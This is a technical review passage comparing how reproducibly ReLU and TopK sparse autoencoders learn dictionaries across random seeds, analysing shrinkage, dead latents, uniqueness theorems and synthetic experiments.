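Dead latents can help explain ReLU's poor score in one study, but not TopK's poor score in another. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the auxiliary loss as part of their general training setup, which suggests that they used it for every SAE type, though they do not confirm this for each one. They also do not report the share of dead latents, but a dead latent near its random start would have no match in other seeds and would count as unstable. Only 0.3% of the latents in their sparser ReLU SAE were unstable, so almost none can have been dead in this way.

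At $k=64$, 9.8% of TopK latents were unstable. Removing them would not close the gap, even if all of them were dead. The table excludes all unstable latents from both types, so it shows the largest effect dead latents could have.

| SAE | Stable share, all latents | Stable share, unstable latents removed |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, L0 of 62 | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| TopK, $k=64$ | 52.2% | 57.9% |
| ReLU, L0 of 91 | 76.4% | 76.9% |
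| TopK, $k=32$ | 61.9% | 65.4% |

ReLU's lead falls from 29 points to 23 at nearly equal sparsity, and from 14.5 to 11.5 at nearly equal reconstruction. Most of the gap therefore comes from TopK latents that reappear in some seeds but not in others, unlike dead latents, which would not reappear in any.

The unstable TopK latents are not dead. On average they activated on 0.18% of tokens, or about one in 550, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. Their directions also concentrate in a part of the activation space that recurs across seeds, whereas leftover random directions would spread over the whole space.

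Rare activation does not explain the unmatched latents well either, since many of those that Paulo and Belrose found were quite active. The crowding study also found that activation frequency was a weak predictor of stability on models other than Pythia-70M, using TopK SAEs with $k=64$ and excluding latents below its activation cutoff. In pairs of one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one activated more often 57% of the time on Pythia-160M, 56% on Pythia-410M and 49% on GPT-2, compared with 50% expected by chance.

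## Whether L1 shrinkage lowers or raises agreement

Most of the TopK latents that fail to reappear under another seed are active, so dead latents leave much of the dispute unexplained. The L1 penalty in a ReLU SAE makes the activations of active latents too small, which changes the decoder directions learned in training. This distortion could make ReLU SAEs less consistent across seeds, but the same penalty could also make them more consistent.

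### Shrinkage in one latent

As the first worked example showed, the L1 penalty lowers a latent's activation by $\lambda/2$ when no other latent is active. If an input $x$ has projection $p$ on the latent's unit-length direction $d$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the activation $a$ is $2a-2p+\lambda$, which is zero at $a=p-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=2$, a projection of 5 becomes an activation of 4, and a projection of 1.5 becomes 0.5, so the strong activation loses a fifth of its value and the weak one loses two thirds.

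Choi and colleagues halve the squared error in their loss, so their penalty subtracts $\lambda$ instead of $\lambda/2$. Penalty weights from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Shrinkage does not change the direction of a latent that always activates alone. If $x=p\,d$, the leftover error is $(\lambda/2)\,d$, which points in the latent's own direction.

### Shrinkage in two latents that activate together

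Now suppose that the input is a sum of two directions, $x=s_1d_1+s_2d_2$, and that their cosine similarity is $c$. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the amounts by which the two activations fall short of $s_1$ and $s_2$. The loss is

$$e_1^2+e_2^2+2c\,e_1e_2+\lambda(s_1+s_2-e_1-e_2).$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $e_1+c\,e_2=\lambda/2$ and $e_2+c\,e_1=\lambda/2$, so each activation falls by

$$e=\frac{\lambda}{2(1+c)}.$$

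With $\lambda=2$, perpendicular latents each lose 1, and latents with a cosine similarity of 0.5 each lose 0.67.

The leftover error, $e(d_1+d_2)$, does not point along either latent. Because each direction has a fixed length, it can be changed only by the part of the error perpendicular to it. For the first latent this part is $e(d_2-c\,d_1)$, which points toward the second latent. Each training step on such an input therefore turns the two directions toward each other. This lowers the loss because closer directions can add up to the same input with smaller activations.

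Inputs that contain only one of the two features turn its latent back toward the true direction, so training settles at a compromise. For two perpendicular features of equal strength $s$, let $r$ be the share of one feature's inputs that also contain the other. If the tilt is small, it is roughly

$$\theta\approx\frac{r\lambda}{2(1-r)s}$$

in radians. With $\lambda=2$ and $r=0.2$, features of strength 5 produce a tilt of about 3 degrees, and features of strength 1.5 produce a tilt of nearly 10 degrees. Even the larger tilt leaves a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the true direction, so the effect is slight unless features are weak or often occur together.

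This formula does not depend on the seed, since the developer chooses $\lambda$ and the data determine $r$ and $s$. Two SAEs that find the same pair of features will tilt them by the same amount, so their latents will match each other better than they match the true directions. Shrinkage can therefore make the recovered directions less accurate without lowering agreement between seeds.

### Evidence that seeds share their errors

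Synthetic data allow a check for shared errors because the true directions are known. Choi and colleagues' synthetic test had 3,072 true directions and also used an exponent to vary how unevenly they occur. At an exponent of 0 all directions are equally common, and at 1 the 1,000th most common occurs a tenth as often as the 100th. The table compares how well each SAE type recovered the true directions with how well its seeds agreed.

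| Exponent | ReLU, recovery | ReLU, agreement | TopK, recovery | TopK, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

At exponents of 0.7 and 1.0, ReLU seeds agree with each other more than with the ground truth, so they must share some errors. If their errors were independent, a wrong latent in one run would match a wrong latent in another only by chance, and agreement should not exceed recovery. TopK seeds agree with each other less than with the ground truth at every exponent.

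Shrinkage is only one possible source of these shared errors. At an exponent of 0.7 the ReLU SAEs had about 120 active latents per input, twice the true number, and at 1.0 they reconstructed the data worse than a constant would. Both types of SAE may also merge common features in the same way under every seed. Still, the table shows that high agreement between ReLU SAEs does not prove that they have found the true directions.

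### Why the penalty might lower agreement

The argument that the L1 penalty lowers consistency starts from the theorem that Song and colleagues use to guarantee a unique dictionary. The theorem requires exact reconstruction, but a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty underestimates every active latent, however long it trains. Their proof also assumes that encoding a reconstruction returns the original activations. With $\lambda=2$, a ReLU SAE encodes a projection of 5 as 4, then encodes the reconstruction as 3. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover ReLU SAEs, although that alone doesn't mean their dictionaries differ between seeds.

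Shrinkage is unlikely to be the main reason ReLU scored only 0.63 in the synthetic test where TopK scored 0.97, although the result seems to support the argument above. The test used 16 true features in 8 dimensions and drew their strengths from a Gaussian, so about half were negative. A ReLU latent cannot be negative, so 16 latents cannot represent both signs of 16 features. The TopK encoder in the proof avoids this problem because it ranks latents by magnitude and keeps their signs. If the experiment used the same encoder, TopK had an advantage unrelated to the L1 penalty.

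The ReLU score is also close to chance. In 8 dimensions, the best match for a direction among 16 random ones has an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.68, and one-to-one matching lowers this somewhat. The ReLU SAEs therefore recovered few of the true directions, a much larger error than the small tilts that shrinkage causes.

### Why the penalty might raise agreement

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a penalty raises agreement between seeds. In their view, many dictionaries reconstruct the activations almost equally well, and each seed ends up at a different one. A penalty or an added constraint leaves fewer of these dictionaries, so different seeds are more likely to reach the same one.

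A two-dimensional example shows how an L1 penalty can do this. Suppose every input has length 5 and lies along one of two perpendicular true directions, and a TopK SAE with $k=2$ has two latents. If the latents point along the true directions, an input along the first direction has activations of 5 and 0, and the error is zero. If both latents tilt outward by 15 degrees, so that they are 120 degrees apart, the same input has activations of about 5.58 and 1.49, and the error is still zero. Every tilt in between also gives zero error, so the TopK loss does not favor the true directions, and the result depends on where training started.

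With the L1 penalty at $\lambda=2$, the dictionaries are no longer equally good: the lowest loss for this input is 9 with the true directions and about 10.3 with the tilted ones. The penalty therefore favors the true directions for every seed, though it also shrinks the activation from 5 to 4 and worsens the reconstruction.

The ambiguity arises because $k=2$ is larger than the number of features in each input. With $k=1$, only the true directions would give zero error. This fits the finding that TopK SAEs usually agree less as $k$ grows. Gerasimov and colleagues argue similarly that HierarchicalTopK has fewer possible solutions than an ordinary TopK SAE because it must reconstruct well at several values of $k$.

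The L1 penalty distorts the dictionary by subtracting from every activation, but it also ranks dictionaries that would otherwise be tied. Both effects grow with $\lambda$, so how agreement changes with $\lambda$ shows which one dominates. On GPT-2, the ReLU SAE with the stronger penalty had more stable latents. In the sweep by Song and colleagues, agreement was highest at the strongest penalty on Pythia but at an intermediate one on Gemma. On these language models, a stronger penalty therefore seems to help up to a point, after which distortion or dead latents may outweigh the benefit.

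### Changing the shape of the penalty

P-Anneal SAEs reduce shrinkage while keeping a penalty. They replace the sum of activations in the loss with a sum of powers, $\sum_i z_i^q$, and lower $q$ from 1 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active latents. For a single latent, the shortfall becomes $\lambda q\,a^{q-1}/2$, which gets smaller as the activation $a$ grows. With $\lambda=2$ and $q=0.5$, a projection of 5 gives an activation of about 4.77, compared with 4 under L1. Song and colleagues also adjusted $\lambda$ during training to keep the strength of the penalty roughly constant, so their test changes the shape of the penalty more than its size.

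| Model | ReLU | P-Anneal | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.474 | 0.611 | 0.818 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.572 | 0.573 | 0.790 |

P-Anneal closes about 40% of the gap between ReLU and TopK on Pythia but less than 1% on Gemma. If shrinkage were the main reason for ReLU's low score, reducing it should have helped on both models.

The size of the gain is uncertain. P-Anneal scored best on both models with an initial penalty of 0.025, the strongest tested, so a stronger one might have scored higher. The sweep also did not match runs on L0 or EV, and a change in the number of dead latents could account for some of the gain on Pythia.

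The result also fits the view that the penalty makes training more consistent, because a P-Anneal SAE still has a penalty that favors some dictionaries over others. A stricter test would remove the shrinkage and keep the rest of the penalty unchanged. Gated SAEs come closer to this, since their L1 penalty applies only to the step that selects which latents are active.

### Refitting the activations

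The refitting step in ConSDL separates the choice of latents from the size of their activations. For each input, Choi and colleagues first solve for the activations with an L1 penalty, then solve again without the penalty, using only the latents that came out active. The decoder learns from these corrected activations. In the example of two latents, the second solution restores both activations to full strength, so no leftover error turns their directions toward each other.

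They tested refitting by removing it. On Pythia-160M, agreement was much lower without refitting, but most latents had also died, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of shrinkage. The CLIP results avoid this problem because no latents died with or without refitting. The table gives these results for dictionaries of 12,288 latents. The duplicate penalty, another part of ConSDL, discourages similar directions from activating on the same input.

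| Variant on CLIP | $\lambda$ | L0 | Duplicate latents | Decoder similarity | Activation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither step | 1.2 | 116 | 9,270 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Refitting only | 0.8 | 116 | 5,564 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Duplicate penalty only | 1.0 | 110 | 56 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.75 | 130 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

In the bottom two rows, where the dictionaries have almost no duplicates, refitting raises decoder similarity from 0.70 to 0.78 and the correlation between matched latents' activations from 0.49 to 0.66. This is the best evidence in these studies that shrinkage lowers agreement. Refitting makes little difference in the top two rows, but both of those dictionaries contain thousands of duplicates, which inflate agreement. The SAEs also differ in L0 by 20 active latents, which could have affected the result in either direction, because agreement on CLIP usually rises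 with L0 for ReLU and falls or changes little for TopK.

The full method still uses an L1 penalty to choose which latents are active, and on CLIP at this width and sparsity its similarity across seeds is 0.78, compared with 0.52 for ReLU SAEs and 0.56 for TopK SAEs. An L1 penalty can therefore help select latents even though it harms agreement by shrinking their activations.

On Pythia, however, ordinary ReLU SAEs with the same width and similar L0 have an agreement score of 0.80, almost the same as the full ConSDL method's 0.81, even though the ReLU SAEs have shrinkage and ConSDL does not. TopK SAEs, which also have no shrinkage, score 0.61. Shrinkage therefore can't be lowering ReLU agreement much on Pythia, unless some other part of ConSDL lowers agreement by about as much as refitting raises it. ConSDL also replaces the encoder, so these comparisons don't show what refitting would do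 for an ordinary ReLU SAE.

### Penalizing the weights instead

If a constraint raises agreement by leaving fewer near-equal solutions, constraints other than an L1 penalty on activations should raise it too. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests this by penalizing the size of the encoder and decoder weights. In its language-model experiments, the decoder directions have a fixed length, so the penalty affects only the encoder.

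The paper trained TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-70M but measured agreement across seeds only for TopK. Among latents still alive, an L2 weight penalty of $10^{-4}$ raised the average similarity to the nearest latent in another seed from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. The share with a decoder match above 0.7 rose from under 10% to about 50%. Most latents collapsed, which left a smaller dictionary and probably accounts for part of both gains.

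A simple calculation suggests why so many latents collapsed. Suppose a latent's encoder direction equals its decoder direction multiplied by a factor $\kappa$, and the latent is active on a share $f$ of tokens with projection $p$. Minimizing the average of the squared error plus a weight penalty $\lambda_w\kappa^2$ gives

$$\kappa=\frac{fp^2}{fp^2+\lambda_w}.$$

With $p=3$ and $\lambda_w=10^{-4}$, a latent active on one token in 100 keeps 99.9% of its activation, but one active on one token in 100,000 keeps only 47%. The rare latent then ranks among the top $k$ less often, which lowers $f$ and shrinks its activation further. L1 shrinkage depends on how strong an activation is, whereas this form also depends on how often the latent is active. It removes the rare latents, which tend to agree least.

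The paper also tested SAEs with an L1 penalty on their activations, trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. It compared three seeds, with 1,568 latents in each SAE. When the encoder and decoder started from the same directions and the decoder length was fixed, only 1.7% of latents (about 27) were shared by the strict definition. Adding an L2 weight penalty raised this to 12.5% of all latents (about 197). Under the looser definition, which requires only a decoder match above 0.7, the share fell from 48% to 43%.

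An L1 penalty on activations was therefore not enough to make both the encoder and the decoder agree on MNIST. This limits how far the effect suggested by Gerasimov and colleagues generalizes, although results on raw image pixels may not carry over to language models.

### Changing how the loss counts errors

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to raise agreement by changing the reconstruction loss of TopK SAEs. The usual squared error gives little weight to directions in which the activations vary little. If one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, ignoring the second leaves only about 1% of the total variance unexplained, so many different sets of latents can fit that direction with almost the same loss. Unstable latents may lie in such directions, since they contribute little to reconstruction.

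Their modified loss gives these directions more weight. If $r$ is the reconstruction error and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the loss is

$$r^{\top}(\Sigma+\epsilon I)^{-\alpha}\,r,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by values near zero. At $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary squared error. At $\alpha=1$ it divides the error in each direction by roughly that direction's variance, which is nearly the same as whitening the activations before training, so the two directions in the example would count about equally.

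Raising $\alpha$ reduced the share of unstable latents but substantially lowered EV. Gerasimov and colleagues show this in a plot without printed values, so the exact size of the trade-off is unclear. Some loss of EV is expected because EV uses the ordinary squared error, which the SAE no longer trains to minimize. The experiment supports the idea that TopK's instability comes partly from directions that the usual loss hardly constrains. It doesn't test an L1 penalty, which penalizes activations and leaves the weighting of errors unchanged.

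Their experiment with pooled latents supports the same conclusion. Every latent selected from the pool had a reappearance rate of at least about 0.3 before the short training run, but some had fallen below that afterward. Ordinary training on reconstruction therefore moved some latents toward less reproducible directions, presumably because these directions reduced the reconstruction error.

### Equal L0 or equal EV

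Because agreement trades off against reconstruction, the comparison between ReLU and TopK depends on which metric is matched. Matching EV instead of L0 roughly halved ReLU's lead on GPT-2 and nearly erased it on Pythia.

Comparing the SAEs at equal L0 means that both use the same average number of latents per activation, which suits a researcher who wants explanations with few latents. But one SAE may then reconstruct less of the activation than the other, and the SAE that reconstructs less can look more reproducible as a result.

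Comparing SAEs at equal explained variance (EV) prevents this, but shrinkage lowers the EV of a ReLU SAE even when its dictionary is good. For example, on synthetic data with equally common directions, Choi and colleagues froze each trained dictionary, discarded the encoder's activations and solved for better ones on each input.

| True directions | SAE type | Recovery of true directions | EV with the encoder | EV with new activations |
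|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | ReLU | 0.983 | 0.659 | 0.885 |
| 3,072 | TopK | 0.982 | 0.812 | 0.920 |
| 6,144 | ReLU | 0.970 | 0.633 | 0.872 |
| 6,144 | TopK | 0.810 | 0.646 | 0.699 |

With 3,072 true directions, the two dictionaries are equally accurate, but the ReLU SAE's EV is 0.153 lower. Replacing the activations reduces the difference to 0.035. With 6,144 true directions, the ReLU dictionary is much more accurate, yet its EV is slightly lower until the activations are replaced. EV as usually measured can therefore rank two dictionaries in the wrong order. Not all of the improvement comes from removing shrinkage. The new activations also correct other encoder errors, and the ReLU SAEs used somewhat more latents per input than the TopK SAEs.

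The fairest comparison would therefore refit the latent activations of both SAE types with the dictionaries frozen, match the SAEs on the resulting EV, and report L0 as well. This would equalize how much of the model's activations each dictionary can explain, without penalizing ReLU for shrinkage. A ReLU SAE would then need fewer active latents to match a given TopK SAE than without refitting. Sparser ReLU SAEs were more stable on GPT-2, so ReLU's lead there would probably fall between the 14.5 points measured at nearly equal EV and the 29 points measured at nearly equal L0.

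## Whether exact sparsity makes the dictionary unique

An L1 penalty can break ties between dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but Song and colleagues argue that it does not need one, because a strict limit of $k$ active latents can leave only one dictionary that fits the data. Any two TopK SAEs that train well would then have to learn the same dictionary. Their argument relies on a theorem with strict premises, and real TopK SAEs must come close to meeting those premises for the theorem to explain why they learn similar dictionaries.

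### The theorem and its premises

A $k$-sparse code is a list of latent activations with at most $k$ nonzero entries. The spark condition requires different $k$-sparse codes to give different reconstructions. If $A$ is the matrix of decoder directions, this means that $Af=Af'$ implies $f=f'$ for any $k$-sparse codes $f$ and $f'$.

For example, a dictionary might contain the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With $k=1$ the condition holds, because no two of them lie on the same line. With $k=2$ it fails, because an SAE could describe the input (0.6, 0.8) either as the third direction alone or as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second.

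The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest set of linearly dependent columns, and the condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than $2k$. In $m$ dimensions any $m+1$ columns are dependent, so $k$ can be at most $m/2$. The earlier example of two latents that could tilt outward without any error had $k=2$ in two dimensions, which is above this limit. Pythia-160M has 768-entry activations, so its limit is 384. Of the six values of $k$ in the sweep, only 640 exceeds it. For the other five, a random dictionary meets the condition with probability 1.

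Song and colleagues adapt their theorem from a 2015 result by Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer. For a dictionary of width $d$, it concerns a special set of

$$n=k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

Suppose a dictionary that meets the spark condition turns a suitably chosen set of $k$-sparse codes into $n$ inputs. If a second dictionary also meets the condition and reproduces all $n$ inputs exactly with $k$-sparse codes, the two dictionaries must be identical up to the order and scale of their directions.

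The value of $n$ comes from a counting argument. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ latents, and the set contains $k\binom{d}{k}$ inputs for each choice. The second dictionary has the same number of choices, so at least $k$ of the inputs in each group must use the same $k$ latents there. If those inputs are linearly independent, the directions of the $k$ latents they use in each dictionary span the same $k$-dimensional subspace. The intersections of these subspaces then isolate the individual directions.

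A TopK SAE keeps $k$ latents by construction, and its loss pushes the reconstruction error toward zero. To obtain the spark condition, Song and colleagues introduce the round-trip property, which requires the encoder $E$ to return $f$ when given the reconstruction $Af$ of any $k$-sparse code $f$. This implies the spark condition because if two $k$-sparse codes satisfy $Af=Af'$, then $f=E(Af)=E(Af')=f'$.

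They also prove that an SAE has the round-trip property if it reconstructs every training input exactly and every $k$-sparse code is the encoder's output for some training input. If an input $x$ produces the code $f$, then $Af=AE(x)=x$, so $E(Af)=E(x)=f$. The proof does not refer to true features, which is an advantage for language models, where nobody knows them.

### How much data the theorem needs

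The number of inputs in the theorem grows extremely fast with the width and $k$.

| | Synthetic test | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Width $d$ | 16 | 16,384 |
| Active latents $k$ | 3 | 20 |
| Possible choices of $k$ latents | 560 | about $8\times10^{65}$ |
| Inputs in the theorem | 940,800 | about $10^{133}$ |
| Inputs in the experiment | 50,000 | 500 million |

The theorem guarantees uniqueness with about 20 times as many inputs as the synthetic test used, but fewer may also be enough. With the test's 50,000 inputs, each of the 560 possible sets of three active features occurs about 89 times on average, which is plenty to identify a three-dimensional subspace. The synthetic data therefore probably do determine the dictionary.

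The same reasoning does not work for Pythia. Its 500 million tokens can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible feature combinations, and almost none would occur twice if all were equally likely. Some combinations must repeat, because features in real text vary widely in frequency and often occur together, but the theorem does not cover that case. Its guarantee therefore cannot explain why TopK SAEs agree on Pythia.

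The premise that every $k$-sparse code occurs in the data is even stricter. Because activations are real numbers, there are infinitely many codes, and no finite dataset can contain them all. Song and colleagues accept that the premise can't be verified on finite data and propose using varied training data as an approximation.

### Why the encoder cannot complete the round trip

More data would not solve the problem, because an ordinary SAE encoder cannot have the round-trip property. The encoder multiplies the input by a matrix $W$ and keeps the $k$ largest values. If we ignore the biases, which do not affect the argument, multiplying the reconstruction $Af$ by $W$ gives $Mf$, where $M=WA$ has one row and one column per latent.

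Suppose $f$ is active on a set $S$ of $k$ latents. For the round trip to succeed at every combination of strengths, the part of $M$ with rows and columns in $S$ must be the identity matrix. If $k$ is at least 2, every pair of latents belongs to some such set, so all of $M$ must be the identity. The identity has rank $d$, but $M$ passes through the $m$-dimensional activation space, so $M$ has rank at most $m$. If there are more latents than activation dimensions, the round trip must fail for some codes.

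This also means that the encoder cannot reconstruct every $k$-sparse combination exactly if the dictionary meets the spark condition. Under that condition, $f$ is the only $k$-sparse code that reproduces $Af$, so an encoder that did so would complete every round trip. Nor can the encoder exactly reconstruct all of the theorem's special set, because that set contains many inputs for every choice of $k$ latents. A TopK SAE with a one-step encoder therefore cannot meet all the premises at once, however long it trains.

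The failure has a minimum size. If the diagonal entries of $M$ are all 1, the average squared value of the other entries is at least

$$\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}.$$

The typical interference between two latents is at least 0.26 in the synthetic test, which has 16 latents in 8 dimensions, and at least 0.035 on Pythia. If all active latents are equally strong and their interference adds up like random noise, the encoder misjudges each activation by about 37% in the synthetic test and 15% on Pythia. A trained SAE can do better by confining the interference to latents that rarely activate together. The theorem's premise still fails more severely in the synthetic test than on Pythia. TopK recovered the true directions in the synthetic test with a score of 0.97, so the theorem can't explain that score.

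In the frozen-dictionary test by Choi and colleagues, with 3,072 latents, replacing the encoder's activations raised the correlation with the true activations from 0.862 to 0.947 for TopK and from 0.833 to 0.975 for ReLU. Both types therefore lose accuracy in the encoder, so L1 shrinkage cannot be the only cause.

The theorem shows that exact sparsity can, in principle, make a dictionary unique even when it has more directions than dimensions. But it gives the same guarantee for any $k$ up to $m/2$, so it cannot explain why agreement between TopK SAEs on Pythia falls steadily at values of $k$ well below that limit. It also does not cover approximate reconstruction, so it does not show that two dictionaries with an EV of 0.9 must be similar. Nor does it show that training will find the exact solution.

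### Synthetic tests with the wrong width or k

In the synthetic test, the SAE had exactly as many latents as true features, and $k$ matched the number of active features. TopK's lead over ReLU in that test is also uncertain for the reasons given earlier. Song and colleagues then tested TopK SAEs under less favorable conditions.

With 160 latents for 80 true features, recovery of the true directions was still 0.95, but agreement between seeds fell to 0.77. The paper attributes this to selection ambiguity, in which several latents resemble the same true feature and the seed determines which of them match. Scoring also accounts for part of the gap, because recovery counts only the 80 best-matched latents while agreement counts all 160.

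With 80 latents for 800 true features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement 0.60, both close to chance. In a version of this test with 20-dimensional activations, recovery was 0.742 and agreement 0.621. In 20 dimensions, a random direction has an average absolute similarity of about 0.67 to its nearest neighbor among 800 random directions, and about 0.56 among 80. One-to-one matching lowers both chance values a little. With the features grouped into 100 clusters whose members occurred together, agreement rose to 0.665 and recovery stayed the same.

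Another experiment varied $k$ from 2 to 16 on data with 40 features in 8 dimensions, with 8 features active on each input. Recovery was best at $k=8$, the true number of active features, and fell sharply below that and more slowly above it. Song and colleagues therefore advise researchers who are unsure to choose a $k$ that is 1.2 to 1.5 times their best guess. The uniqueness theorem can't explain this result, because $2k=16$ is more than the 8 dimensions, so no dictionary could meet the spark condition. The advice may not generalize. In the toy model described earlier, TopK did best at a $k$ of about 4 and scored only 0.53 at $k=6$.

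### Larger synthetic dictionaries

Choi and colleagues used synthetic data closer in size to real activations, with 768 dimensions and about 60 active directions per input. They trained every SAE on one million inputs for five passes, with as many latents as true directions. In the earlier recovery comparison, where ReLU moved ahead as the dictionary grew, all directions were equally common. The table shows agreement between seeds when the frequencies also vary. Each cell lists ReLU and then TopK, and a higher exponent means more unequal frequencies.

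| Width | Exponent 0 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.83 | 0.39 / 0.69 |
| 6,144 | 0.94 / 0.67 | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.43 / 0.62 | 0.17 / 0.51 |
| 9,216 | 0.62 / 0.15 | 0.48 / 0.39 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.20 / 0.43 |
| 12,288 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.39 / 0.25 | 0.30 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.36 |

ReLU autoencoders agree better across seeds in seven of the eight settings with an exponent of 0 or 0.5, and the two types tie in the eighth. TopK autoencoders agree better in all eight settings with an exponent of 0.7 or 1.0. In these data, feature frequency therefore determines which type agrees better, and width mostly changes the size of the gap.

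TopK's lead at an exponent of 1.0 is partly because the ReLU SAEs there reconstructed the inputs worse than a constant would at every width. L0 also differed between the two types. With 6,144 equally common directions, the ReLU SAEs used 76 latents per input and the TopK SAEs used 60.

The ranking in these data also does not hold for language models. Choi and colleagues found ReLU ahead in 16 of their 18 language settings, even though word frequencies in text are very unequal and Song and colleagues use a similar distribution to imitate the features of a language model. So unequal frequencies do not favor TopK in general. Real activations must differ from the synthetic ones in some other way that matters, such as correlations between features, which the synthetic data leave out.

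The table also tests the uniqueness argument. A random dictionary in 768 dimensions almost surely has a spark of 769, far above the 120 that the condition needs at $k=60$. Yet with 9,216 equally common directions, agreement between TopK SAEs was 0.15, about the chance level. One premise failed because the number of active directions varied, and roughly half the inputs had more than 60. But this was also true at a width of 3,072, where TopK agreement was 0.97.

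The data still contained enough information to find the dictionary. ConSDL, which has no one-step encoder, reached an agreement of 0.99 on the same data at a width of 9,216 and 0.96 at 12,288. It selects latents with an L1 penalty and has no fixed $k$, so exact sparsity was not necessary for a reproducible dictionary. Avoiding a one-step encoder is not always enough, though, because the matching-pursuit SAE also does so and its agreement fell from 0.98 at a width of 6,144 to 0.18 at 9,216.

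Choi and colleagues also tested iSAE, a variant of TopK that comes closer to meeting the theorem's premises. Like the encoder in the proof, it keeps the $k$ largest values by magnitude and preserves their signs. It also adds a training term that discourages different sparse codes from giving nearly the same reconstruction, a stronger form of the spark condition. With 3,072 equally common directions, agreement between seeds was 0.75 for iSAE and 0.97 for ordinary TopK. Across the image and language models, iSAE's decoder directions agreed slightly better than TopK's (0.77 against 0.73), but its activations agreed much less (0.43 against 0.69).

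Encouraging the theorem's conditions during training did not make the SAE as a whole more reproducible. The test is inconclusive because the strengths in the synthetic data were all positive, which gave signed activations no advantage, and because the study used only one weight for the extra training term.

### Features that share a plane

The true features in these tests pointed in random directions, which makes the spark condition easy to meet. Gerasimov and colleagues built a case that violates it, using 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features, all with strength 1. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark of this dictionary is at most 3, while uniqueness at $k=8$ needs a spark above 16.

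Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with $k=8$ from several seeds. The latents for the 80 general features reappeared in almost every run and matched the true directions closely. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared at a rate of only about 0.25. As a group, though, these latents covered a more similar low-dimensional region across runs than chance would produce. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs found the shared region but divided it up differently.

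A rate of 0.25 suggests that this account is incomplete. Two directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 when they are within about 46 degrees of each other, so if every SAE had spread 20 latents around the plane, nearly all would have had a match in the next run. Most of the latents must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane or clustered in a few directions within it.

The data also contained more information about the individual features than the SAEs extracted. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which only one unstable latent was active and clustered the part of each input that the other latents left unexplained. This partly recovered the true directions in the plane, even though the spark condition failed, because an input with only one of the 20 features active shows that feature's direction clearly.

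The experiment shows that dependent features are enough to make TopK SAEs learn different directions in different runs. It included no ReLU SAEs, so it does not show whether training with an L1 penalty would have produced the same directions every time. The setup is also much simpler than a language model. In GPT-2, the unstable latents spanned an effective 59–65% of the 768 dimensions (more than 450), compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises from dependent features.

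### Why training may stop at different dictionaries

Even if only one dictionary fits the data best, training may not reach it, because an SAE's loss is non-convex and can have several separate low points. Swapping two latents in a best solution doesn't change the function the SAE computes, so both versions have the same loss. If the loss were convex, the average of the two versions would also be a best solution. But averaging them gives both latents the same direction, halfway between the originals, which is usually much worse.

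Agreement scores don't depend on the order of the latents, so they are lowered only when seeds reach minima of the loss with different latent directions. Brzozowski and Chung argue that SAE training is underdetermined, so many regions have equal loss and different seeds end up in different ones.

A TopK SAE can also get stuck at a poor dictionary because latents outside the top $k$ get no updates. Suppose that every input is one of two perpendicular features with strength 1, and that an SAE has two latents, no biases and $k=1$. Latent A points halfway between the features and has a raw value of 0.71 on every input, while latent B has a raw value of 0.3. The SAE always keeps A, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. Turning A toward either feature reduces the error on half the inputs but raises it equally on the rest. Moving A to one feature and B to the other would remove the error, but B gets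 no updates because it is never active.

In a ReLU SAE, both latents would be active and learn, although a latent whose value is negative before the ReLU could be trapped in the same way.

An auxiliary loss would rescue latent B, which counts as dead because it never activates. In a real SAE, a latent like B may be active on other inputs, in which case it does not count as dead and the auxiliary loss does not help it. Gerasimov and colleagues and Choi and colleagues used an auxiliary loss in their TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues did not, so an auxiliary loss cannot explain the lead of their TopK SAEs.

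Another obstacle is TopK's discontinuity, which Paulo and Belrose suggested as a cause of its lower agreement. Suppose two latents have raw values of 1.01 and 1.00, and only one place remains in the top $k$. A tiny change in the encoder can swap them, which switches the reconstruction from one decoder direction to the other. The gradient captures the effect of small changes to the active latents, but not the effect of a swap.

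This account predicts that ReLU reproduces better, which fits the results of Paulo and Belrose but not those of Song and colleagues. It is also largely untested, because none of these studies measured the loss between two trained SAEs, for example by matching their latents and then moving gradually from one set of weights to the other. If the loss rose sharply along the way, the two SAEs would probably be in separate low points. Running this test on both types would show whether TopK has more low points.

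### Aligned training

Brzozowski and Chung tried to reduce this freedom by linking the encoder to the decoder. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's encoder and decoder directions are separate weights, and nothing requires them to be similar. Brzozowski and Chung define a latent's alignment score as the inner product of its encoder direction $e$ and decoder direction $d$.

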